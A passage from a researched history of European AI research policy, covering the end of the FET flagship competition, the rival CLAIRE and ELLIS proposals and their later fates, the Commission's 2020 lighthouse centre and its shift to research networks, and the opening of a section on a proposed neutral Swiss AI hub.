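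That July, the German physics magazine Physik Journal reported in *Kein Zuwachs bei der Flotte* (2019) that the Commission had acted partly on feedback from member states and researchers. The Commission said the first three flagships had shown that large, long-term programmes could work across Europe, and that the six candidates might still get money as "large-scale research initiatives" on terms to be settled later. Christian Ehler, who had negotiated the programme for the Parliament, wanted to finish the selection and launch two or three. But the Parliament also wanted tighter control of the flagships' budgets, and its spokesperson had told reporters that this was "to avoid costly mistakes". The trouble at the Human Brain Project very likely contributed to that caution, although the Commission did not give it as a reason.

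None of these reasons concerned AI. The same decision ended the hopes of the solar-energy and cell-therapy teams, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission thought of Humane AI's science. It is better evidence of political priorities. EU politicians had secured the quantum flagship outside the open competition because they thought Europe had to keep pace in the field. They could have made the same case for AI, but they did not give it a flagship.

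### HumanE-AI-Net

The consortium scaled back its ambitions. It promised to work out everything needed for "a full Flagship project" in one version of its project summary, ISTI-CNR's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us*, on an Italian partner's website. In the official record, CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence*, the corresponding phrase is "future projects in the topic".

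The next project was HumanE-AI-Net, one of the networks of excellence that the EU funded from 2020. Buggenhout listed it that December as the follow-on to Humane AI, funded with what remained of Horizon 2020. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists a coordinator in Kaiserslautern, where DFKI has its headquarters, and 59 other participants, so the membership had grown considerably. The participants planned joint research, summer schools, online courses, an industrial doctoral programme and a "Virtual Laboratory" for sharing results.

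The budget shrank far more than the ambitions. As Hansson reported in *Umeå University partner in 50 million Euros AI research*, the Commission divided €50 million among four networks and a project to coordinate them. Humane AI alone had planned to spend that much in six months. An even split among the networks would have given HumanE-AI-Net at most €12.5 million, or about €200,000 for each organisation. The €12.5 million is roughly an eightieth of the billion euros in Slusallek's slides, and a fortieth of what the EU would have contributed if it had paid half.

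## CLAIRE and ELLIS: two rival plans from European researchers

While Slusallek's consortium was competing for a flagship, European researchers published two more ambitious plans. An open letter of 24 April 2018 proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS, which would employ leading machine-learning researchers at sites in several countries. On 18 June, Slusallek and two colleagues published their plan for CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, which would link laboratories in every branch of AI and give them a large central facility to share. Both groups feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, but they disagreed about which research and which parts of Europe should get the money.

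### The ELLIS letter

The people behind the letter worked at some of the strongest centres for machine learning in Europe and Israel. Cyber Valley's *Spitzenforscher fordern europäisches Institut für maschinelles Lernen*, a notice from a research alliance around Stuttgart and Tübingen, lists among their employers the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, the French computing institute Inria, ETH Zurich, the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and the universities of Cambridge and Amsterdam. TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* counts 20 signatories, whereas Nature's *Europe's AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) reports that almost 200 researchers wrote the letter. Probably about twenty people launched it and the others endorsed it later, since the website invited readers to add their names.

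The signatories argued that Europe was losing its best people. American companies were constantly trying to hire nearly everyone at the top of Europe's few world-class centres. Much basic research had moved into companies, which paid better than universities and still gave researchers a good deal of freedom, so universities were losing the people who would have taught the next generation. ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems* preserves the letter's earlier wording and lists American laboratories that had opened near the universities, including those of Amazon and Apple in Cambridge, Facebook in Paris and Google in Zurich. The signatories thought these companies had come largely to compete for local staff, but also made the cities more attractive to students and trained people who later founded start-ups.

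The letter gives no figures for how many researchers had left. Its signatories were well placed to know, because they were the kind of researchers the companies wanted, but they also stood to gain from the well-paid posts they proposed.

Their most distinctive claim was that outstanding people were scarcer than money. "There is no shortage of funding for AI research," they wrote, but it was extremely hard to attract the few scientists whose presence draws others. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that China and North America were investing far more than Europe. Perhaps they meant that Europe had the wrong kind of funding, since a university could win a grant for a three-year project more easily than it could offer a permanent post at a salary near Google's. The only European jobs they named as competitive were directorships at Max Planck institutes and full professorships at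 ETH Zurich.

Within a year, they were much more worried about equipment. ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) warned that a shortage of compute was starting to limit European groups and was contributing to Europe's declining share of top publications. It called for a country the size of Germany to spend €25 million on suitable computers in 2019, and for Europe as a whole to spend about four times that. This qualifies the original claim a good deal, because even a very well-paid professor still had a reason to move to Google if they lacked computing power.

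### A laboratory in several countries

ELLIS was to be an intergovernmental organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has laboratories in several countries and funding from 21 European states. The signatories thought existing funding schemes were too slow. They wanted to start in 2018, with France and Germany as the likely core, and to include Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Israel because of their strong research centres.

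ELLIS would have its own permanent scientists at institutes next to the best university departments. Their careers would run from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor, and junior staff would learn within four years whether they had a permanent post. Part-time fellows would keep their jobs at a university or company and normally spend at least a month a year at an institute. Doctoral students would get their degrees from a university but spend at least a year at a second ELLIS site.

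A committee of researchers working in other countries, most of them ELLIS fellows, would choose each country's fellows. The signatories intended this to keep standards equally high everywhere and national politics out of hiring. Researchers could found companies based on their inventions, and ELLIS would take only a modest share as long as the company started in a partner country.

Each laboratory would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years, about the scale of a major Max Planck institute. If the annual budget rose steadily from zero, a laboratory would cost about €250 million in its first decade. Six laboratories, one in each country where the signatories worked, would cost about €1.5 billion.

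The host country would pay for its own site. In the revised letter on its website, ELLIS (2018) also asks hosts to guarantee free housing, childcare and international schooling for visitors. The founders hoped the EU, host governments, foundations and companies would fund fellowships and studentships.

At EMBL and CERN, member states pay into a common budget. ELLIS's members would have shared control over hiring but spent most of their money at home, which made fair return almost automatic. A country with no strong department, or without €250 million to spare, would have gained much less, mainly the chance for its researchers to become part-time fellows or students elsewhere.

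Winfried Kretschmann, the premier of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, quickly backed the letter, but he described it as an initiative to create a European network, which was much less than it had asked for. His science minister, Theresia Bauer, expected Cyber Valley to become an important node in that network and noted that the state was already investing about €76 million there. A regional government could support a network without giving up any control over whom its institutes hired.

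### CLAIRE's network and hub

Slusallek launched CLAIRE with Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at Leiden University, and Morten Irgens, a vice-rector of Oslo Metropolitan University. In its own history, CLAIRE says it was inspired by ELLIS and by a declaration that April in which 25 European countries promised to do more for AI research. Six hundred senior researchers and other prominent figures signed the vision document at its launch. They came from all areas of AI and, according to DFKI, included top researchers from 20 countries.

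Hoos and colleagues proposed a network of existing and new laboratories across Europe. The laboratories would agree on the most important research questions and work on them together. Some would become "centres of excellence" that supported the smaller groups in their region. The network would also get a new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub.

The hub was the expensive part. It would have a large data and computer centre, which CLAIRE described as "Google-scale" in a short summary of the plan. It would also have robotics and usability laboratories, and test facilities for self-driving vehicles, advanced farming and automated scientific experiments. Researchers throughout Europe could use its collection of datasets. Programmers, hardware technicians and interface specialists would support visitors.

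Researchers would not have permanent jobs there. They would come for a sabbatical or a project and use equipment they could not find elsewhere. The founders envisaged an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists gather for short meetings. Riksen (2018), in *Toward a Vibrant and Exciting AI Scene*, quotes Hoos as rejecting "a new elite institute that draws all the good people away".

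Hoos's objection applies to ELLIS, though he didn't mention it in that remark. If an ELLIS institute in Tübingen hired the best professor in Prague, Europe would keep a scientist who might have gone to Google, but Prague would still lose a teacher. CLAIRE's hub would host that professor for only a term. But a few months at a hub is a weak counter-offer to a permanent job in California. CLAIRE planned fellowships to make staying in Europe more attractive, and it wanted to award much of its money based on a researcher's record instead of a long application. Its example was a German scheme that gives up to €1.25 million based on five pages.

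### A distributed "CERN for AI"

Hoos and colleagues called CLAIRE "the distributed 'CERN for AI'". They borrowed CERN's way of working, in which scattered laboratories plan joint research around a central facility. They expected CLAIRE to be more spread out than CERN because AI had "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility". They also wanted much closer ties to industry, so that companies could use new findings quickly.

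CLAIRE was closer than ELLIS to CERN in how it worked, because its hub would have relied on visiting scientists. ELLIS was closer to CERN in legal form, although its letter did not use the CERN name.

The founders' remark about a single facility weakens their case for a Google-sized hub, as a similar concession had weakened Marcus's case in Geneva. Frank van Harmelen, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who supported CLAIRE, gave Riksen a better argument, one much closer to the reason physicists share an accelerator. He said researchers needed infrastructure and data at Google's scale, which big companies supplied in the United States and China, and that it made no sense to build it again in every European country.

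CLAIRE's leaders insisted on the hub that autumn, after The Economist predicted that the European Commission would fund a loose network without one. In CLAIRE's *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, they agreed that such a network would probably be ineffective. They argued that Europe needed a place to scale up its methods until they could compete with the best in the world.

The closer ties to industry raised the question of who would own the results, which the vision document left open. It deliberately omitted details of organisation and finance at that stage. The ELLIS letter is more specific, requiring that researchers be free to publish any joint work between industry and publicly funded scientists. Van Harmelen wanted AI to be a public effort like the sequencing of the human genome, with the knowledge in the public domain, which goes further than anything in CLAIRE's own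 plan.

CLAIRE's leaders often said they wanted the "brand recognition" of CERN, meaning a common label for European AI research that would be known worldwide. Hoos and colleagues argued that work associated with a famous name gets much wider exposure, while the scientists and their laboratories keep the credit. The label was also meant to help stem the loss of talent. Hoos told Riksen that young people were leaving for the excitement elsewhere, and he wanted Europe to have an exciting AI scene of its own. He also hoped for the "fantastic hallway conversations" that physicists have at CERN.

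CERN, however, became famous for its accelerators and for what physicists discovered with them. Several hundred laboratories would not become famous just by putting the same name on their papers. CLAIRE's brand therefore depended on the hub or on a joint discovery, and either would have been difficult to get without a great deal of money.

Even sympathetic writers sometimes left out CLAIRE's central building. Schommer (2019), in *Ein europäisches CERN für die Künstliche Intelligenz*, presented CLAIRE to newspaper readers in Luxembourg as a European CERN for AI. But he used "CLAIRE hubs" to mean the regional centres and did not mention a central one, so the plan he described was a network of excellence.

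### Value alignment and human-level AI

CLAIRE's vision document contains two short passages about AI safety. One concerns value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Hoos and colleagues listed it with fairness, transparency and explainability among the open issues in AI's social impact that CLAIRE should study. They wanted trustworthy systems that benefited people and were "aligned to European values". They did not say how to do the research or how much of it CLAIRE should fund.

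In the other, bolder passage, the founders said they wanted an "AI manifesto" comparable to the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned that nuclear weapons could end human life. The AI manifesto would set limits on the responsible use of AI and anticipate the consequences of creating "general, human-level AI" and of deploying specialised systems. It would also define how to assess, partly by measurement, whether a system stayed within the limits. Including a method of assessment was a good idea, because the limits would be hard to enforce if nobody could test whether systems met them.

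Their comparison suggests that the founders took the danger seriously, but safety hardly figures in what they asked governments to fund. The hub's test facilities were for vehicles, farms and laboratory automation. CLAIRE's summary of its funding needs ranges from fellowships and large joint projects to summer schools and awards, with no separate item for research on alignment or control. The plan gave far more space to keeping talent in Europe and competing with other regions than to safety.

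The original ELLIS letter touches on the subject only in a hope that European values would help shape AI's impact. In a passage added after CLAIRE's launch, the ELLIS signatories described learning-based methods as Europe's "best chance to approach human-level general intelligence". They treated such intelligence as a goal, while CLAIRE's founders wanted to set limits on it first.

### All of AI or machine learning

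CLAIRE summed up its vision as "all of AI, all of Europe". ELLIS had not promised to cover all of either, and wanted to concentrate on machine learning and the fields it had transformed, such as computer vision and speech recognition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked for both Google and the University of Toronto, strongly supported this choice. ELLIS (2018), the press release on its founding as a society, quotes him as urging Europe to "focus its major AI investments on deep learning" if it wanted to keep up.

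CLAIRE added automated reasoning, planning, search, robotics and systems of several interacting agents. Its leaders argued that Europe was strong in these fields and that future applications, including self-driving cars, would combine them with learning. They also thought that people would trust machines only if the machines could explain their decisions, and that this required more than machine learning. In their memo they rejected the idea that all modern AI could be reduced to machine learning.

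ELLIS's revised letter gave a less flattering account of the dispute, tracing CLAIRE to researchers whose areas machine learning had not directly affected and who, after reading the ELLIS letter, called for money for every field. This is probably partly true, since CLAIRE's early supporters included many established figures in logic and planning, but Hoos was himself a professor of machine learning. The two camps also overlapped. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks goes back to the early 1990s, and the data scientist Nuria Oliver supported both plans. Inria, where some of the ELLIS signatories worked, was one of CLAIRE's largest institutional supporters.

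ELLIS made the better scientific bet. Neural networks had already transformed speech recognition and translation by 2018, and they later took over most language processing and much of the work on reasoning and planning that CLAIRE wanted to fund separately. CLAIRE's founders were right that developers would combine techniques, but learning is still at the core of those systems. A European laboratory that divided its compute evenly among all the fields on CLAIRE's list would have had less for neural networks.

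This is much clearer in hindsight. In 2018, government officials were getting different advice from two groups of distinguished professors, and each group recommended the kind of research most of its members did.

### All of Europe or the best sites

The disagreement over membership was about what would make Europe competitive. ELLIS's founders thought a laboratory's quality depends on a few outstanding people, so money should go where such people already worked or could be persuaded to go. The original letter names Cambridge, Zurich, Tübingen and Paris as Europe's strengths. The revised version omits the cities and welcomes interest from scientists in other countries. It also argues that part-time fellows, who could live anywhere in Europe, would raise standards across the continent.

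CLAIRE's founders wanted to include every country because they thought Europe's talent was too scattered for a small group of countries. They acknowledged in their memo that it was tempting to work only with the strongest economies and a few committed governments, which would find it easier to agree. They also wanted to spend some of the money on bringing researchers and groups just below world class up to that level. This approach gave smaller countries a reason to support CLAIRE, but it made the plan more expensive and harder to start.

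Location was a bigger problem for CLAIRE than for ELLIS. The ELLIS signatories expected cities to compete for a laboratory, and they insisted that academic excellence should be the only criterion. But ELLIS could have several sites, so a country that lost one round could apply again. CLAIRE had only one hub to award, and its partners would have faced a contest like the one that delayed ITER for eighteen months. CLAIRE's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019) reports that about 100 experts at a meeting in Rome discussed criteria for the site and a process for choosing it. They never reached the stage of choosing between cities.

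CLAIRE also asked for far more money. Its summary suggests total funding of about ten times a FET Flagship's, over at least ten years, from the EU, national governments and industry. That means roughly €10 billion, or €1 billion a year, which CLAIRE compared to CERN's budget. CLAIRE did not say how the three funders should split the cost.

ELLIS's estimated cost of €1.5 billion for six laboratories looks modest by comparison, although it would have bought less compute. Its greater advantage was that it could grow one country at a time, because a single government could build and open a laboratory. CLAIRE's hub needed commitments from the EU, several national governments and some companies before anyone could order the computers.

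The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals and coordinate their work. The plans were compatible in principle, because ELLIS's permanent staff could have visited CLAIRE's hub. Still, each group kept its own name, membership and list of requests to governments.

### From CLAIRE to CAIRNE

CLAIRE gathered supporters quickly, and its *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018) reports more than 2,100 of them in 29 countries by September 2018. That month about 100 participants met in Brussels, where officials from the Commission and the French government welcomed the initiative. The participants decided that they could not wait for suitable public funding and would start by combining the resources they already had. They also agreed that they could not reach their goals without large-scale, coordinated funding.

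By March 2019 more than 250 research groups and institutes had joined CLAIRE's network. The network later grew to over 400, with more than 24,000 employees in 37 countries, and 3,900 people had signed up as individual supporters. The employees worked for their own universities and institutes, and CLAIRE did not pay them. Early on, CLAIRE's three founders did most of the work as volunteers, with help from their employers.

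CLAIRE opened a headquarters in The Hague and offices in Saarbrücken, Prague, Rome, Oslo, Brussels, Zurich and Paris. These were administrative offices without research equipment. Nine governments, the European Space Agency and more than thirty scientific associations sent official letters of support, though such letters commit a government to very little.

On 31 January 2020, CLAIRE became an international non-profit association under Belgian law. This gave it legal personality and let it take part in EU-funded projects, but unlike CERN, it had no member states obliged to fund it. It represents its members' interests, promotes European AI, helps researchers find partners abroad and joins bids for EU grants. It later changed its name to CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe.

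Nobody provided the €10 billion or built CLAIRE's hub, with its Google-scale data centre and the robotics laboratories and test facilities around it. CAIRNE has the network, which CLAIRE's leaders had said would not be enough on its own.

### ELLIS after the letter

ELLIS's founders set up a society on 6 December 2018 in Montreal, during NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. Companies that had agreed to support it included Bosch, Siemens and Porsche, as well as Amazon, Facebook and Google. The April letter had complained about American companies hiring away Europe's researchers, but those companies had good reasons to support a European network. They had laboratories nearby and would recruit from the people it trained.

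The founders then divided their plan into stages. By April 2019 an EMBL-style laboratory was a "long-term goal" that required strong commitment from national governments and coordination between them. The founders asked interested countries to form a working group. In the meantime, existing institutions could set up smaller ELLIS units with at least €1.5 million a year, a twentieth of a full institute's eventual annual budget. The founders also wanted €10 million a year for a doctoral programme and another €10 million for awards to keep new PhD graduates in universities.

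ELLIS had 17 units by December 2019, in ten European countries and Israel, and 30 by September 2020, according to a presentation on its progress (ELLIS, 2021). Most were groups of researchers at existing universities or institutes. Bernhard Schölkopf, for example, helped lead the Tübingen unit from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute, according to idw. In September 2020, the heads of the Max Planck Society, the French research agency CNRS, Aalto University in Finland and other institutions signed ELLIS's declaration asking governments and the EU for support. The Commission had already agreed that March to fund ELISE, a network of excellence built around ELLIS.

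ELLIS's doctoral programme also began in 2020. The first round attracted 1,339 applicants, and supervisors nominated another 50 people already working with them. The programme reported 75 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at 53 institutions in 14 countries. Each had to work with a second institution, or with a company, for at least six months, half the period the letter had proposed. Split equally, the €605,000 mobility fund would give each about €8,000, enough for travel and some rent, but salaries had to come from elsewhere. ELLIS called the scheme a "metaprogram" on top of existing graduate programmes.

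The institutes took longer to set up, and the first opened in Tübingen in 2023, funded largely by a private foundation. Another followed in Finland. They come closest to what the letter described, with well-funded posts meant to attract researchers from abroad. But each is a national institution under a shared name, and no treaty binds them.

ELLIS was still expanding in 2026. Universität Hamburg's *Fünf Hamburger Wissenschaftseinrichtungen bündeln ihre KI-Forschung im europäischen Netzwerk ELLIS* (2026) describes a joint unit formed by five Hamburg research institutions. Another unit, in North Rhine-Westphalia, began work in October, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *ELLIS Unit NRW Scientific Kick-off* (2026). The network had more than forty sites by then. ELLIS chose 160 new fellows and scholars for 2025 and 2026, all of whom must belong to a unit or a research programme. It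 also invited a new round of doctoral applications in 2026.

The intergovernmental laboratory was never established. ELLIS has no council of member states and no budget that those states must fund. It also did not create the common career path that would have let a scientist rise from junior researcher to director within a single European organisation. ELLIS now describes itself as a network of excellence.

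On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the Commission announced a joint laboratory that was not directly based on either CLAIRE or ELLIS. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators of the European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The initial funding is about a tenth of what CLAIRE wanted over ten years. The seven initial members are closer to ELLIS's small core of willing countries than to CLAIRE's "all of Europe".

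## The European Commission's plan for a lighthouse research centre

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, proposed a major AI research centre for Europe, which it called a "lighthouse centre". The Commission had dropped the flagships less than a year earlier. CLAIRE's leaders took the proposal as support for their own central hub. In April 2021, the Commission instead gave the name to a group of research networks. It had invited bids for the first of these networks seven months before the White Paper appeared.

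### What the White Paper proposed

The Commission's white paper set out policy options for comment, covering regulation as well as research, and described the lighthouse centre in only a few sentences. The Commission wrote that Europe could not keep its fragmented landscape of AI centres, "with none reaching the scale necessary to compete with the leading institutes globally". A lighthouse centre would coordinate their work, become a world reference for excellence in AI, and attract investment and the best researchers. A later passage on skills added that it would draw talent from all over the world. These references to talent suggest that scientists would work at the centre, though most of the wording would also fit a well-regarded coordinating office.

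The Commission cited an estimate that Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. It wanted public and private investment in the EU to exceed €20 billion a year over the next decade, but it did not specify the lighthouse centre's share of this money, its site, its number of staff or its legal form.

In the action meant to put this part of the White Paper into practice, the Commission promised to help create "excellence and testing centres", in the plural, with European, national and private money and "possibly including a new legal instrument". The action does not mention a lighthouse. The Commission had proposed a dedicated budget only for the testing centres, where developers would try out new AI applications.

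The lighthouse centre would have had less secure funding than CERN. CERN's members are bound by treaty to contribute, whereas the White Paper relied on seven-year EU programmes and on governments and companies that had not yet agreed to pay anything. Membership would also have been a problem, because some CERN members were outside the EU. Switzerland and Israel had never joined, and the United Kingdom had left less than three weeks before the White Paper was published.

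CERN does pure research, whereas the Commission wanted its centres and networks to focus on sectors in which Europe could become a "global champion", such as health, transport, finance and farming. The White Paper did not cover military AI, but a footnote recommended synchronising defence research projects with the EU's civilian programmes. A ban on military work like CERN's would make that very difficult.

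The EU already pooled money for supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking based in Luxembourg. The Commission and 25 countries set it up in November 2018 with about €1 billion from public and private sources, according to Charlotte Stix's 2021 survey of the EU's AI ecosystem. The Commission could have proposed a similar body for AI without asking governments to negotiate a treaty, so the lack of a legal form was probably not the main obstacle.

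### One centre or several

Stix's survey mostly describes the position in early 2019, a year before the White Paper. She lists three proposals for a European AI laboratory, which are ELLIS, CLAIRE and Marcus's CERN for AI, and gives the status of Marcus's as "unclear". She treats his idea as European, although he had asked for a global mission, which shows how far the meaning of "CERN for AI" had already shifted. She says the EU was good at large scientific collaborations but had had limited success applying that experience to AI. She also notes that the supporters of ELLIS and CLAIRE had agreed to push together for computing resources "at Google scale".

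The two groups agreed on much less once the Commission seemed ready to build a research centre. Times Higher Education interviewed both within a week of the White Paper's publication for *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Holger Hoos of CLAIRE saw the White Paper as a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN. He wanted a hub that could host up to 800 researchers, because competing with a company like Google sometimes required bringing the right people together in one place.

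Hoos also responded to some governments' fear that a central hub would undercut their national AI strategies. He said no country would lose its professors to the hub, because its researchers would only be visitors, who would receive large grants in return for spending part of their time there. This did not settle which country would host the hub.

ELLIS wanted several sites. Nuria Oliver, a board member, asked for a "network of excellence" and compared it to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. This was much less than the intergovernmental laboratory on that model that ELLIS had requested in 2018. Daniela Diaconu, ELLIS's scientific coordinator, said that AI now covered so many needs that no single organisation could address them. Her objection is stronger against a centre that would cover health, finance and farming at once than against a shared computing facility, which researchers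 in all those fields could use.

Another ELLIS founder, the machine-learning researcher Max Welling, also opposed a large central laboratory. He told Research Professional News (2020) that machine learning and AI were "a very distributed endeavour". This was true of European research at the time, but the Commission had just identified that dispersal as the problem.

### The networks already under way

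The Commission had been planning networks since at least April 2018, when it promised to strengthen Europe's AI research centres and help them work together. According to Stix, the tasks of the Commission's expert group on AI included advising on a pan-European network of laboratories. The resulting call for bids opened on 9 July 2019 and closed on 13 November, according to *Robotics & AI in H2020* by the Commission official Cécile Huet.

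The European Commission's call *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* offered about €12 million each to up to four networks, and another €2 million to a project to coordinate them. Each network had to agree on a research agenda, run exchanges and doctoral programmes with industry, and spread its findings to other European laboratories. Together, the networks would form a "virtual laboratory". Bidders had to show that they already had access to the data, computers and robots they needed, so the grants were mainly for people and joint projects.

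CERN itself considered bidding. Its staff listed their reasons in *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, an outline dated 2 September 2019. Many CERN departments were doing AI research, often on a best-effort basis, and a grant would help to organise and pay for it. CERN also needed a lasting network of skills and computing for its future experiments. The staff also wanted the new networks to give scientific research as much weight as industrial and social applications.

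The outline proposed a hub with regional "mini-hubs", each offering computing, research, applications and contacts with local users. CERN was talking to four supercomputing centres, to cloud companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and to chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia. It had many university contacts but had not yet worked out how they would fit together. The bid also needed partners in fields such as medicine, cars and finance, and the staff thought someone else should lead that part.

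A separate group at CERN, which works on passing technology to outside users, was developing its own idea for an AI centre of excellence at CERN where companies could get advice. According to the outline, the centre might also become a point of contact between industry and the network. CERN's staff were designing a bid to fit a €12 million grant, and much of what they wanted was help with physics. Neither plan was for a CERN for AI in the sense of a large new laboratory.

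The four networks that won had other themes, so CERN either did not submit this plan or lost. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* (2020) announced the results in March, a month after the White Paper. TAILOR would work on the foundations of trustworthy AI, HumanE-AI-Net on human-centred AI and AI4Media on AI for the media. The fourth, ELISE, was ELLIS's network. Hoos would lead VISION, the coordinating project. DFKI pointed out that CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five winning projects.

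CLAIRE had therefore done very well in a competition for something it considered inadequate. The phrase "seed funding" suggests that CLAIRE's members expected much more money to follow. €50 million over about four years is about €12.5 million a year, roughly 1% of CERN's annual budget.

### The public consultation

The European Commission took comments on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020. CLAIRE's first reaction, which DFKI published, welcomed the lighthouse centre as "a European AI hub". CLAIRE's formal reply was more qualified, and AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) quotes Hoos as calling the White Paper "a compelling blueprint" that lacked important details.

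CLAIRE tried to supply some of the missing details. It again asked for shared computing and temporary stays, and it also wanted the site to be chosen transparently, using politically neutral criteria that outsiders had checked.

The Dutch think tank Rathenau Instituut (2020) noted that the White Paper did not say whether research should take place on one site or at centres across Europe. It granted that a single site could benefit from economies of scale, build a global reputation and make collaboration easier. But it preferred a distributed network, partly because it thought a network better suited the Commission's hope of using EU money to attract contributions from industry and national governments. It did not explain why, but fair return is the likely reason.

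The institute also wanted the benefits to reach more countries, since several governments in central and eastern Europe already felt they got too little EU research money. It thought AI projects were more likely to succeed if researchers worked near the hospitals, schools or public offices that would use their work. It recommended a central agency with a substantial budget to coordinate the centres and pass on what each had learned, rather than a loose association.

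Research Professional News' *Respondents favoured supporting existing networks over creating a new AI centre* reports that 86 per cent of respondents considered support for existing research networks very important, while 64 per cent said the same of a new lighthouse centre. Respondents could favour both, and 64 per cent is high for a centre that nobody had properly described. The figures do not measure European opinion in general, because people chose whether to reply and members of existing networks had an obvious reason to do so. Still, the result gave the Commission a respectable argument for supporting existing networks, the cheaper option.

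### From a centre to a set of networks

The European Commission changed its plan on 21 April 2021 in the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review*, which lists joint actions for the Commission and the member states. The Commission promised to set up "an AI lighthouse for Europe, as announced in the White Paper", but no longer called it a "centre". The lighthouse would now be an alliance of research organisations with a common roadmap, built on the four existing networks and future ones. The Commission also encouraged member states to set up regional and national centres, which would help to form a "distributed European AI lighthouse".

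The Commission's only stated reason was that, in this arrangement, "Europe's diversity will stimulate healthy competition" instead of fragmenting the field. This is more a prediction about the networks than an argument against a single centre. Fourteen months earlier, the Commission had said Europe's many centres were too small to compete, and it did not explain why linking them would now be enough. It did say it had used the consultation replies in planning more networks, so the preference for existing networks probably had some influence.

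Funding may also have favoured several centres over one. The EU had just created a pandemic recovery fund of €672.5 billion in loans and grants to member states, with a fifth proposed for digital spending, and the plan suggested that governments use some of it for national AI centres. The fund was by far the largest new source of public money available, but national governments would spend it, which made it much harder to use for a single centre.

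ELLIS supported the new version. It argued in *Ambitious multi-centric European AI lighthouse moving forward* that AI research, unlike particle physics, does not need a unique and expensive central facility. It predicted that a single site would absorb much of the EU's funding but not the talent, and that researchers at Europe's best existing centres might then leave for other continents. ELLIS also presented its case to members of the European Parliament, according to PR Newswire's *ELLIS is making progress with an ambitious multicentric approach to Artificial Intelligence*. It had an interest in the outcome, since its 34 units had committed more than €300 million of their own funding over five years and stood to gain from support for existing sites.

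ELLIS was right that AI researchers do not have to work in one place. They can use a computer remotely, whereas physicists have to build their detectors at the accelerator. But somebody still has to buy the computer, and in 2019 ELLIS itself had warned that a shortage of compute was holding European groups back. The Commission knew that the need for compute was growing quickly, and noted in its 2021 plan that the largest language models had grown more than 1,500-fold in two years. It proposed a larger budget for EuroHPC, whose supercomputers serve scientific and industrial users in general, but no computing centre dedicated to AI research.

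The first call for bids to use the new name opened in June 2021. The European Commission's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, subtitled "Pillars of the European AI lighthouse", defined each pillar as a network specialising in one topic. It also traced the start of the lighthouse to the 2019 call, which had closed three months before the White Paper introduced the term. DevelopmentAid's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* (2021) puts the budget at €9 million and records that only two consortia applied.

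The Commission's call was for research on safe and secure AI, so safety research got its own budget, which neither CLAIRE nor ELLIS had requested. The Commission wanted ways to measure how well a system withstands faults and attacks, techniques for protecting privacy, and explanations clear enough for people to detect and prevent harm. These are useful in almost any AI system. The call did not mention the concern of many AI risk researchers that people could lose control of very capable AI.

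A second call, in 2022, was subtitled "Expanding the European AI lighthouse" and covered new approaches to AI, including better ways of learning from small amounts of data. The European Commission asked for the best European teams on each topic to form a "strongly connected virtual institute", in which they would collaborate and compete. Neither lighthouse call offered money for a central site.

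## Foreign-policy proposals: a neutral Swiss hub and a multilateral institute

The Commission and the researchers who lobbied it debated how to organise AI research within Europe. Two proposals from foreign-policy analysts started from relations between states and paid more attention to who could join. *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Fischer and Wenger, 2019) proposed a laboratory in Switzerland open to every country. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposed an institute in the United States for that country and its like-minded partners.

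### A neutral hub in Switzerland

In March 2019, the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, published a paper by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger. They thought governments had come to see AI as a strategic resource to build up at home and keep from competitors. States were funding research, blocking some foreign investment and considering limits on exports. If states believed that moving first would bring a lasting advantage, they might deploy immature systems and cause accidents. Countries outside the race would also lose, because they would depend on a few foreign companies and on other governments' decisions.

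Fischer and Wenger recommended science diplomacy, which uses research cooperation to improve relations between states. Scientists share methods and standards, so they can work together and form lasting contacts even when their governments disagree. AI researchers seemed especially suited to this because they already worked across borders and posted many of their results online for anyone to use. Fischer and Wenger cited CERN and the International Space Station as precedents.

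This is essentially the Cold War case for scientific cooperation, although Fischer and Wenger do not mention the Cold War. CERN kept up contacts with Soviet physicists, but on research with no obvious military use. The space station is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Russia joined in the 1990s, when its relations with the United States were unusually good, and China has never been a partner. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval.

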